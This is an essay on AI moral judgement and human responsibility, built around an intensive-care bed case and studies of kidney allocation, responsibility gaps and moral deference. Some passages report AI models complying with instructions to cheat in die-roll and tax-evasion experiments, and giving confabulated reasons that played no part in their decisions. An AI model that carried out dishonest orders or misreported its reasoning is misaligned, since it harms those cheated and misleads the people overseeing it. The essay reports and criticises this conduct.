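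Kim and Flanigan also describe a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which found that language models have amplified versions of some human biases in moral decisions. One is omission bias, the tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. Another is a wording effect, in which rephrasing a yes-or-no question can reverse the decision. The wording effect is plainly a fault. Omission bias is harder to assess, because people who think it's worse to take a patient off a ventilator than to refuse them one would call that a moral constraint rather than a bias.

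### Two patients and one kidney

Few studies give models and people the same cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) does, with a problem close to that of the single bed. It took pairs of imaginary patients from earlier experiments with human participants and asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which patient should get the one available kidney.

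The models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but diverged from them when the considerations conflicted. In one set of comparisons, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and general health. People usually put age first but might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

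A rule of this kind is cruder than a weighted sum, in which a large enough advantage in health could make up for a difference in age. It is also very different from the view that one fact can change how much another matters. Yet any of these models could probably write a fluent paragraph about balancing competing considerations, which is a good reason to test their decisions as well as their justifications.

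In the cases that people found most controversial, the models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had been waiting. The models therefore favoured the kinds of benefit that a cost-benefit analysis counts, even though they had no explicit sum to compute.

The human majority isn't a moral standard. People gave more weight to obesity than the models did, and some of that may be prejudice. The participants came mostly from Western, educated populations, and real kidney allocation involves medical and legal constraints that the study left out. A model that disagrees with the participants has different priorities, but deciding whose are better requires further argument.

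The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. In a set of 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Part of this is to be expected, because asking one model the same question sixty times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than polling a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues answer that a hospital would use one system repeatedly, so its patients would face that system's narrow range of answers. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, because the choice of patient shouldn't depend on who is on duty, but a confident answer can hide disagreement among reasonable people.

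The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it fairly often but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Chang wants AI to do nearly the opposite, by recognising hard choices and presenting them to people.

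Further training on human decisions improved models' predictions of people's choices. Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, though a simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78%. Models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models they include are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in Zhu and Lazar's study, which also reports the most favourable results. The evidence on distractors, pressure and kidneys comes from older or smaller systems. It shows which faults a hospital should test for, but not whether a current model has them.

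### Good verdicts, understanding and agency

Even if a future model passed all these tests, some philosophers would deny that it makes moral judgements, because they think a judge has to act for moral reasons. Two doctors might both give the bed to B, one because B needs it more and the other because B's family is rich. They reach the same verdict, but only the first has judged well. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce them for the right reasons.

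It helps to separate three claims that people often run together:

- The system gives good verdicts, meaning that its recommendations and stated reasons hold up across a wide range of cases.
- It understands them, so that it grasps why a promise or a patient's need counts, and doesn't merely reproduce what people write about such things.
- It is a moral agent, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define as being able to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does.

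The computer scientist Joseph Keshet disputes the claim about agency in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), where he argues that only an agent with commitments can be morally responsible. We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, because only the deception expresses a commitment.

Keshet continues that an agent can have a commitment only if its thoughts mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. The agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own, as people do when they recognise that they have broken a promise. Keshet thinks language models can meet neither condition, because they learn statistical patterns in text and then sample from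 them. The same prompt may produce different answers on different runs, but this is because the sampling is random, not because the model chooses between answers.

Keshet is right about randomness, but the rest of his argument relies too much on describing the mechanism. A description of neurons firing wouldn't mention reasons either, and Keshet allows that meaning might have a physical basis. Moor argued similarly in 1979, against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that what looks capricious at one level of description may be perfectly lawlike at another. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He writes that developers don't use sampling during training, but in reinforcement learning a model generates its own answers, and the training rewards the better ones. The model therefore learns from more than predicting human text, though this doesn't prove that it grasps reasons.

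Keshet's better arguments are about what models lack. A model that has learned only from text has never seen a hospital bed or been in pain. A model may also say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking one in another, without treating either view as binding. Freire and colleagues report a similar worry, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable one. But researchers can measure this instability, and later models might have less of it. If Keshet would still say that a perfectly stable model lacks commitment, then instability isn't his real objection.

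Functionalists in the philosophy of mind reply that a mental state is defined by what it does, including how it connects to other states and to behaviour. On this view, anything with the right organisation understands, whether it is made of neurons or chips. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour, but most functionalists also care about what happens between input and output.

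Whether language models understand moral reasons remains open. There is some evidence that a model can form an internal representation of its subject and use it. Freire and colleagues describe a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello but developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's moves changed too. The evidence that models do the same with morality is thinner. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that researchers could tell moral from neutral content by examining even the earliest layer of a model called OLMo-2. But a model could separate the two that early mostly by vocabulary, and Freire and colleagues caution that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it properly.

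Brophy offers a more practical functionalism. He assumes that language models have no moral understanding and are not agents, but argues that this needn't prevent their use. He judges a system by whether it reliably behaves as a human moral agent would, responds to morally relevant facts, accepts correction and gives satisfactory explanations. He accepts "sound confabulation", his term for good reasons that the system supplies after the fact.

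Most of this is sensible advice for a hospital, which needs good recommendations more than a system with an inner life. But confabulation is a problem even by Brophy's practical standard. Suppose the system explains that A should keep the bed because A arrived first, when an irrelevant remark in A's notes actually decided the recommendation. The stated reason is sound and the recommendation may be right, but the next patient who arrives first, without such a remark, may lose the bed. Stated reasons that play no part in a decision are no guide to later ones, so reliability depends on the connection between the system's reasons and its decisions.

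### When instructions run out

Companies are already asking AI models for something like judgement. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants them to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while still respecting people's intentions and accepting their oversight.

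Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, with faithfulness as the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Much of a model's judgement is therefore about what people want, though it should also consider foreseeable harm and the circumstances of those affected. If a doctor asked a model to rank patients and the notes mentioned a promise to one patient's family, a model following the Spec would presumably point out the promise and leave the decision to the doctor.

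OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet this request and is exploring new training methods, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In the kidney study, the difficult cases were the ones on which the models and the people disagreed.

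## The argument that someone must answer for the decision

Suppose a later model handled even the difficult cases as well as the best doctor. If it gave the bed to A and B died, B's family would still want to know who had decided that, and a high score on a benchmark wouldn't be much of a reply. Many people think this is reason enough to keep a person in charge. Their argument is:

1. Serious moral decisions need someone who can answer for them.
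2. AI systems cannot answer for decisions.
3. A person with the final say can.
4. So a person should have the final say over serious moral decisions.

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) writes that the problem with computers' decisions is that they are different in kind from human ones, not that they will be morally worse. People harmed by another person can tell that person so, which may help them come to terms with what happened and win public recognition of it. She thinks saying that a computer wronged someone makes little more sense than saying that a heart attack violated its victim's rights.

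### What B's family might want

"Answering for a decision" can mean at least four things, and they don't all require a person with the final say.

| What the family might want | What it involves | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Resenting or punishing someone who was at fault | Only a person or body that was at fault |
| An account | Hearing why A got the bed, and whether that was justified | Someone who knows the reasons |
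| Compensation | Receiving payment for the harm | The hospital, the supplier or an insurer |
| Forward-looking duty | Knowing that someone had the job of preventing the harm | Whoever chose, tested and ran the system |

The claim that someone must answer for a serious decision is most plausible when "answer for" means explaining it, rather than paying compensation or taking blame. Compensation needs only a fund, and the hospital could pay B's family the next day while refusing to explain anything. In many cases where a patient dies, nobody deserves blame, and a doctor could explain the decision fully without having done anything wrong.

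Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. She takes it to mean answering to the people an action affects, as human beings and not as data points. She complains that debates about military AI have mostly replaced this with questions about whether a system complies with the law. A hospital could make the same mistake by sending B's family a certificate that its software had passed an audit.

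### Whether a machine could answer

Alrawashdeh thinks a computer could be responsible only if it understood the weight of moral reasons, which would require it to be conscious and able to feel pain. But people often hold companies responsible, even though companies don't feel pain. Danaher (2022) writes in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that the philosopher Christian List has proposed treating some AI systems in a similar way.

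The comparison shows that an entity doesn't need feelings to bear some kinds of responsibility. But a company also has money to pay damages and officers who can explain a policy, change it and lose their jobs over it. The hospital's system has none of these. A law could give it a compensation fund, but that would only cover the damages.

A language model could write B's family an explanation, perhaps a kinder one than a tired doctor would give, but the reasons in it may have played no part in the ranking. The model also can't promise the family that the hospital will do things differently. So the claim that AI systems can't answer for decisions seems right about the systems hospitals could use now, but that could change if the systems or the law changed.

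### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that if a learning machine can't answer for what it does, the people who built it or use it may not be able to either. Traditionally the manufacturer or operator answers for what a machine does, because they control how it works. But nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a machine that learns from experience, so Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which machines cause harm that no person can fairly be held responsible for.

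Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits what would normally be called a war crime, its programmers may not have foreseen the attack and its commander may not have controlled it. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so armies shouldn't use these weapons. This objection is separate from the claim that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity.

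Matthias's argument may prove too much. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely act without full knowledge or control, and that if this were enough to remove responsibility, human responsibility would make no sense. A doctor who prescribes a drug can't predict which patient will have a rare reaction to it, but still answers for prescribing it. A hospital has similarly chosen to use a ranking system it can't predict.

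Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace responsibility to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines aren't fitting targets of blame, then nobody is, and the demand to hold someone responsible is mistaken.

The second half of this is too quick. Nobody minds that no one is responsible for the movements of the planets, because we don't expect anyone to be, but B's family does have grounds to expect an answer. A doctor who chose between the patients would have owed them an explanation, and the hospital can't remove that obligation by installing software. Tigard does allow for repairs after the event, such as measures against designers, programmers or users. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that the opacity of neural networks makes it hard to ensure such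 measures track the harm the network caused, and that fixing a network afterwards doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

### Tracing the decision back to people

A more constructive reply is to design systems so that some person can always answer for them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain:

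- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

The hospital's system would fail the tracking condition if it ranked A first whether or not A had refused ventilation. It would fail the tracing condition if the doctor knew nothing about how it worked, the managers had read only a brochure before buying it, and the engineers had never heard of the hospital's admission policy.

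A system can respond well to immediate reasons and still miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that slows, merges and yields correctly but ignores the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a ranking system might respond to every change in a patient's blood pressure but ignore the hospital's commitment to keeping its promises.

Tracing responsibility for a decision doesn't have to lead to the person with the final say. Alrawashdeh gives the example of a nurse who sorts emergency patients by following the hospital's guidelines. A young woman arrives with chest pain, and the nurse puts her low in the queue, as the guidelines require, because women of her age rarely have heart problems. She has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines overlooked cases like hers, the people who wrote them are responsible, since the nurse applied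 them correctly.

Alrawashdeh calls writing the guidelines an "original" decision and applying them a "derivative" one. She would let computers make derivative decisions if a person has agreed to take responsibility for them. By that standard, the system could choose between A and B without anyone's approval, as long as the hospital had set the rule. The argument's first two premises therefore require only that some person answer for the choice, possibly whoever wrote the admission policy. But Alrawashdeh admits that the two kinds of decision are often hard to tell apart. In the Allegheny tool, much of what worked as policy was hidden in the choice of target and variables. A hospital might likewise not realise how many original decisions it had left to its supplier.

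Baum and colleagues develop a similar idea for AI agents that take many small actions. One of their examples is an agent that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve each one, there would be little point in having the agent. Instead she sets its aims and limits in advance, says which cases it must refer to her, and revises these instructions after reviewing what it has done. If the agent turns out to have cut a student off from supervision by declining meetings, she has to justify her instructions and her checks, even if she never saw the messages. Baum and colleagues say a system should not be used until people can properly oversee it in this way.

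The practical case for giving up the final say is weaker in intensive care, because a hospital makes far fewer decisions there than there are emails, and each one matters far more. Still, the email example shows that a person can answer for a machine's decisions without approving each one.

### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the difficulty is an abundance of responsible people, not a gap in responsibility. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener agrees that the driver isn't to blame, but thinks it would be callous for the driver to say that the accident was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. If the parents ask, the driver owes them an explanation, an acknowledgement of his part in the accident and an assurance that he had taken care.

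Kiener concludes from this that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. He calls this strict moral answerability. It differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may face punishment or have to pay damages even after showing that they took every precaution.

In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole accident, and would be even if a dozen testers and regulators had also contributed to it.

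Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't recognise this as genuine moral responsibility. Many hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident doesn't. Even so, it describes well what B's family could reasonably ask for. They may accept that nobody did anything wrong and still be offended if nobody will talk to them.

With so many people involved, nobody can in practice hold every engineer, tester, manager and doctor answerable, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer to take responsibility. This gives others permission to hold that person answerable, so doing so is no longer unfair. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* makes the related proposal that clinicians take responsibility together for decisions that rest on a system whose workings they can't see.

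The head of intensive care could agree in advance to answer to the families of all patients whom the system ranks second. To do this properly, the head would need access to the records and the power to change the system, but wouldn't need to approve each admission. But someone answering for hundreds of decisions they never saw might just read out a prepared statement. A doctor who examined both patients that night can tell the family much more.

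### When the person with the final say takes the blame

Giving someone the final say doesn't guarantee that they can answer for the decision. Suppose the doctor has one minute to approve the ranking, and the screen doesn't show that B is ill because the hospital gave them the wrong drug. After B dies, the log shows that the doctor approved A, but an inquiry finds that the system had never received the record of the error.

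Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. As Danaher describes it, people unfairly blame the human user of an automated system, who usually had no say in its design, instead of its owners and controllers. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* raises the same concern about the law, where the nearest human operator may be the wrong person to hold liable. The hospital might even prefer to keep the doctor in place because a doctor is easier to discipline than a supplier.

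A person with the final say can answer for the decision only under certain conditions. Philosophers usually require that the person knew enough about the situation and that their actions made a difference to the outcome. A doctor who has one minute and an incomplete record may meet neither requirement.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how people feel when they have fewer choices. They had 274 participants watch ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do or reject every option. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions.

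In the first nine rounds, the system always left the correct action available. The tenth round ended in a crash whatever participants did, so everyone had experienced at least one failure before rating their own responsibility.

Participants with one available action decided faster and more accurately than the other groups, but felt less responsible for the crash. They also felt they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. Participants rejected every option in less than 2% of decisions.

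The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, because the researchers built the system to be right and participants with one option could hardly choose anything else. The finding about responsibility is more useful, because a doctor who can only approve or reject a ranking is in much the same position as those participants and may feel that the decision was never really theirs.

But people can feel responsible without being responsible. Giving participants a second action to choose from was enough to restore the feeling, so a designer could make a doctor feel responsible by adding an option that no sensible person would choose. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". The participants were also watching simulated flights with no real consequences, and most of them presumably knew little about drones. Doctors have professional duties that might make them feel responsible even with one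 option.

### Handing over a hard choice

People may also welcome having less to answer for. Earlier studies, mostly using imaginary cases, found that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people a real decision in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total.

Participants could let a $5 donation go to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. Both treatments can save lives. In the versions with real consequences, the researchers carried out about one decision in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision over and never learn the outcome. Some could hand it to another participant and others to an AI system.

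In both experiments, people were more willing to hand the decision to an AI system than to a person. In the first, 17% handed it over when the delegate was an AI system, compared with 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people in every group still said they would decide for themselves.

People who could delegate to an AI system did so more often when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.7% compared with 25.9%), while people who could delegate only to another person did so less often (15.9% compared with 20.7%). The first group also rated AI's moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real, at 2.81 on a five-point scale compared with 2.63. The second group's average rating was 2.47 in both cases.

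Hüholt and Szech think people were partly persuading themselves to trust the AI. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned wanting to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility. The researchers had told participants nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the decision themselves, so there was little reason to expect it to choose better than they did.

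The change in ratings is small, and some participants may sincerely have thought that AI was good at comparing charities. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to AI, but the study can't show whether delegating reduced the feeling or whether people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate. Even so, it gives a reason to be cautious about relying on the human's final say. A doctor who is supposed to check the ranking has a motive to believe that it is good if the choice between A and B is painful.

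Delegation can also make it easier to do something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. About 95% were honest when they reported ten rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

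| How participants instructed the machine | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Choosing example data to train it on | about 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

With the dial, people could get the machine to cheat without telling it to report a 6 when the die showed a 2. A hospital manager might likewise hesitate to write the rule "remove patients from ventilators when someone else would gain more" but be comfortable turning up a setting called "efficiency". If the hospital wants someone to answer for its system, it should make that person write out the rule.

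Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine agents given written instructions. When an instruction asked for complete dishonesty, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 complied about 95% of the time with the die rolls and about 60% of the time in a similar experiment on tax evasion. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions. These models are now old, so we can infer little about current systems from the percentages. But the human refusals suggest that some people won't carry out a wrongful order, which is a reason to keep people involved even apart from having someone to answer for the decision afterwards.

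### Danaher's case for some gaps

So far everyone has treated the loss of a responsible person as something to prevent. Danaher thinks it can sometimes be a benefit. His argument is about tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and every option leaves a moral remainder. His main example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients. He describes three ways of coping with such choices:

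- Illusionism is convincing ourselves that the choice isn't tragic. The doctor might say that the total favoured A, so there is nothing to regret. This avoids distress and lets people get on with their work, but it rewards ignorance and may collapse if the doctor meets B's family.
- Delegation is passing the choice to someone or something else, as when two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field ask an arbitrator. The arbitrator may be better placed to decide. But the burden can pile up on a few people, like the moderators who look at traumatic posts so that Facebook's users don't have to, and those who always delegate may lose the ability to decide for themselves.
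- Responsibilisation is making the choice and accepting responsibility for it. Many people admire this most, and it develops moral character. It also exposes the doctor to guilt and to blame from anyone who would have chosen differently, even though no option was free of wrong.

Danaher argues that delegating a choice to a machine creates less of a burden than delegating it to a person, because the machine can make the choice without suffering over it. People get this benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome. If the hospital let the system choose and then held the doctor responsible, the doctor would bear the burden again.

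Danaher limits the claim to tragic choices where people are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs. He also thinks people still need to make enough hard choices themselves to keep their moral abilities in use. The argument assumes that machines don't suffer, and would fail for any that did.

He considers the objection that a lottery would spare people the burden just as well. He agrees that it sometimes would, but thinks a machine that weighs reasons is better when the claims aren't evenly balanced or when there are too many considerations for a person to take in, as in dividing a budget among many hospitals.

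Another objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that managers who let a machine allocate resources remain as responsible for the result as if they had chosen it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows isn't, and that people shouldn't bear so much responsibility for tragic choices. He compares the machine to the arbitrator, whose ruling is separate from the farmers' decision to ask for one. But the comparison partly works against him, because the farmers can ask an arbitrator to justify the ruling, while with a machine it is still unclear who could do so.

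Critics also worry about "agency laundering", in which an organisation hides its part in a harm behind a complex system. Danaher admits the risk. He wants people to discuss openly whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it, and suggests that social insurance funds could compensate those who suffer unexpected harm. But B's family could receive compensation and still not know why B didn't get the bed.

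The last objection is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. Human judges can be vague about how they balance different ideas of fairness, for instance, while programmers have to put the balance into code. Danaher answers that designers could deliberately build a system that doesn't reveal how it weighs things. This is his least convincing reply, because if nobody can see how the system weighs A's claim against B's, it is hard to be confident that it engages with the trade-offs, which was his own condition for delegating. A sympathetic reviewer, Rebecca Crootof in Jotwell (2022), still expects to argue for closing such gaps, though with more nuance.

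He does show that the doctor's distress matters. People who insist that a human must decide rarely mention what it is like to make these decisions night after night. But his argument is mainly about the burden of choosing and the blame that follows, and the hospital could relieve the doctor of both while still giving the families an account of the decision. It could adopt a public rule for choosing between patients, let the system apply it, and have the head of intensive care explain the rule and its result to anyone who asks.

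How much this helps depends on the version of the case. If the bed is empty and the two claims are about equal, a lottery would spare the doctor just as well as a machine would, and nobody would need to trust hidden weights. If A is already in the bed under a promise and B is ill because the hospital gave B the wrong drug, the hospital also has to explain its own conduct. Even if it left the choice to a machine, somebody would still have to tell B's family about the mistake.

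## The argument that a person should understand the reasons and not only defer

B's family might also ask why the hospital's mistake wasn't reason enough to give B the bed. A doctor who had only followed the system could tell them that it recommended A and that its advice was usually good. Both statements might be true, but neither explains why the promise to A counted for more than the harm the hospital had done to B.

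Philosophers call what this doctor did moral deference, which means accepting a moral conclusion because an adviser states it, without understanding the reasons for it. Almost nobody worries about deferring on facts. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers someone who wonders whether eating meat is wrong. This person can take a friend's word that animals suffer, and can talk the question through with the friend, but it seems odd to give up meat only because the friend says eating it is wrong.

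A ranked list makes it hard to separate deferring to a forecast from deferring to a moral judgement. A doctor who follows the list may think they are only trusting a forecast when they have also accepted a moral conclusion.

This doctor authorised the moral decision and chose whom to trust, which people can do well or badly. But the doctor did not judge A's claim to be stronger, because they never compared the claims. How much that matters depends on what understanding the reasons would have added to the decision.

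### What understanding adds

Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why A should keep the bed can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can work out that A should stay from the fact that the hospital made a promise. If they are told that A should stay, they can give the reason. They can also do both in a similar case.

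A person can know the right answer without having these abilities. The doctor may know from a reliable system that A should stay, but not know whether A should still stay if a porter with no authority had made the promise. Hills compares moral understanding to practical skills, which people mostly learn through practice. An adviser can therefore pass on a conclusion much more easily than the understanding behind it.

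The most practical benefit of understanding the reasons is that the doctor can better handle the next case, which may differ in a way the advice didn't cover. Understanding also helps the doctor justify the decision to others. A doctor who has only memorised the system's explanation can recite it to B's family, but will struggle to answer their follow-up questions.

Hills and McGrath put more weight on acting well. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change out of self-interest, and so does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Hills thinks much the same of a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right, even if he means well. *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (McGrath, 2026) raises the worry that pure deference leaves people unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

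The argument about moral worth is the least persuasive one to offer a hospital. Patients care a great deal about who gets the bed and whether anyone can explain the decision, but probably much less about the moral worth of the doctor's action. The arguments about the next case and about justification are stronger because they concern what happens to patients and their families.

Several philosophers doubt that moral deference is a problem. According to Hills, Julia Markovits argues that a patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's word seems to do the right thing for a good reason, so someone who acts on trustworthy moral advice may too. Hills answers that this overlooks the difference between the doctor, who recommends the medicine because of what it does, and the patient, who takes it because the doctor recommends it.

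Paulina Sliwa attributes our unease about moral deference to the examples philosophers use. They tend to imagine an adult who has to ask whether it is wrong to kill innocent people, and we are troubled by the adult's ignorance rather than by the asking. A doctor torn between two options already knows such basic things, and most people would think it sensible for the doctor to ask a wiser colleague.

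*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list is too narrow because it can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. A doctor who has sat with families after the staff withdrew treatment may understand what a promise means to them but explain it badly. A hospital that tested its doctors' understanding by asking for reasons might underrate this doctor and overrate an articulate one.

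### The case for deferring

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that taking someone's word gives at best knowledge, not understanding, but argues that this only makes deference less than ideal, not bad. *Moral Deference* goes further, arguing that deferring to a moral expert can be admirable and sometimes obligatory, because people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal.

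In a hospital, the patients bear most of that risk. Suppose that in 100 choices between two patients, the system would choose rightly 90 times and the doctor 80 times, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would both be right in 72 cases and both wrong in 2. They would disagree in the other 26, with the system right in 18 and the doctor in 8. A doctor who always insisted on their own view would wrong ten more patients than one who always deferred, and it would be hard to justify this to those patients on the ground that the doctor was exercising moral understanding.

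The same figures support an argument for understanding the reasons. A doctor who could tell in which of the 26 disagreements the system was wrong would raise the number of right choices from 90 to 98. To do that, the doctor has to know something about why each answer is right, or at least notice when the system has missed something.

Hills agrees that some people should defer. She uses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and so should take the word of women who see it better. Hills also compares moral judgement to drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to imitate them. So the two sides disagree more about whether Peter loses anything by deferring than about whether he should defer.

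The figure of 90 is the weak point in the case for deference because, as Moor saw, nobody can simply count correct decisions where standards are fuzzy. Hills notes that doubts about who is reliable also apply to our own moral judgements, so we can't assume the doctor is more reliable. Still, the case for deference only works if the system is more reliable than the doctor, and nobody has yet shown that for choices between patients.

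### An authority, a questioner or a source of reasons

How much a doctor defers also depends on what the adviser is for. *AI as IA* (2025) contrasts two proposals. Giubilini and Savulescu imagined an expert adviser that would work out what the user's stated values imply, using far more information than any human expert could process. Lara and Deckers preferred a Socratic adviser that would ask questions to make the user think more carefully.

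Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that people should treat an AI system's output as one reason among others, though he is writing about expert knowledge in general and not about morality. The opposing view is that the system should be treated as an authority whose answer replaces your own reasons, because if it reliably outperforms you, mixing your reasons with its answer will probably make you less accurate. Lange rejects this view because people may assume that the system has already considered everything they know.

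Suppose A is in the bed under the hospital's promise, B is ill because of the hospital's mistake, and the doctor asks for advice.

| The adviser's role | What it might tell the doctor | What the doctor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | That A should stay | Decide whether to trust it |
| Questioner | To consider what the hospital promised, and whether moving A would be right if B had fallen ill by chance | Work out an answer |
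| Source of reasons | That it favours leaving A because of the promise, that B would gain more, and that it has no notes from the past hour | Weigh this against everything else they know |

An adviser built on Giubilini and Savulescu's plan would have to use the hospital's values rather than those of the doctor on duty.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour the questioner in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*. They compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window. The friend who looks out sees the rain for herself and no longer depends on anyone's word. People can learn this way even from an unreliable source, which is an advantage if the source is a language model. But they can learn only as much as their patience and ability allow. A doctor with two critically ill patients has little time for Socratic dialogue, though the same questions would be useful in training,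 or to a committee writing the admission rules. The questioner isn't neutral either, because an adviser that never asks about the promise may lead the doctor to forget it.

Lange's proposal suits the bed case best. He argues that people should not defer to the system in four situations: when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when it shows bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable adviser disagrees, and when the person knows something the system probably didn't factor in. If a nurse has just heard A refuse ventilation, the last situation applies and the doctor should reconsider.

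But when none of the four conditions applies, Lange's rule is to defer. A doctor who found that none applied and accepted the advice would have checked the system without weighing A's claim against B's. And if nobody has validated the system for moral choices, the first condition always applies, so the doctor would have to do the weighing in every case.

### Whether unused moral skill decays

Doctors who rarely have to weigh such claims may get worse at it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls this moral deskilling. On this view, people who always take moral advice lose some of their ability to judge, just as people who always navigate by satellite lose some of their sense of direction. Losing one's sense of direction matters little as long as the satellites work, but Vallor thinks people who couldn't act justly or compassionately without help would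 be diminished as human beings, even if the help never failed.

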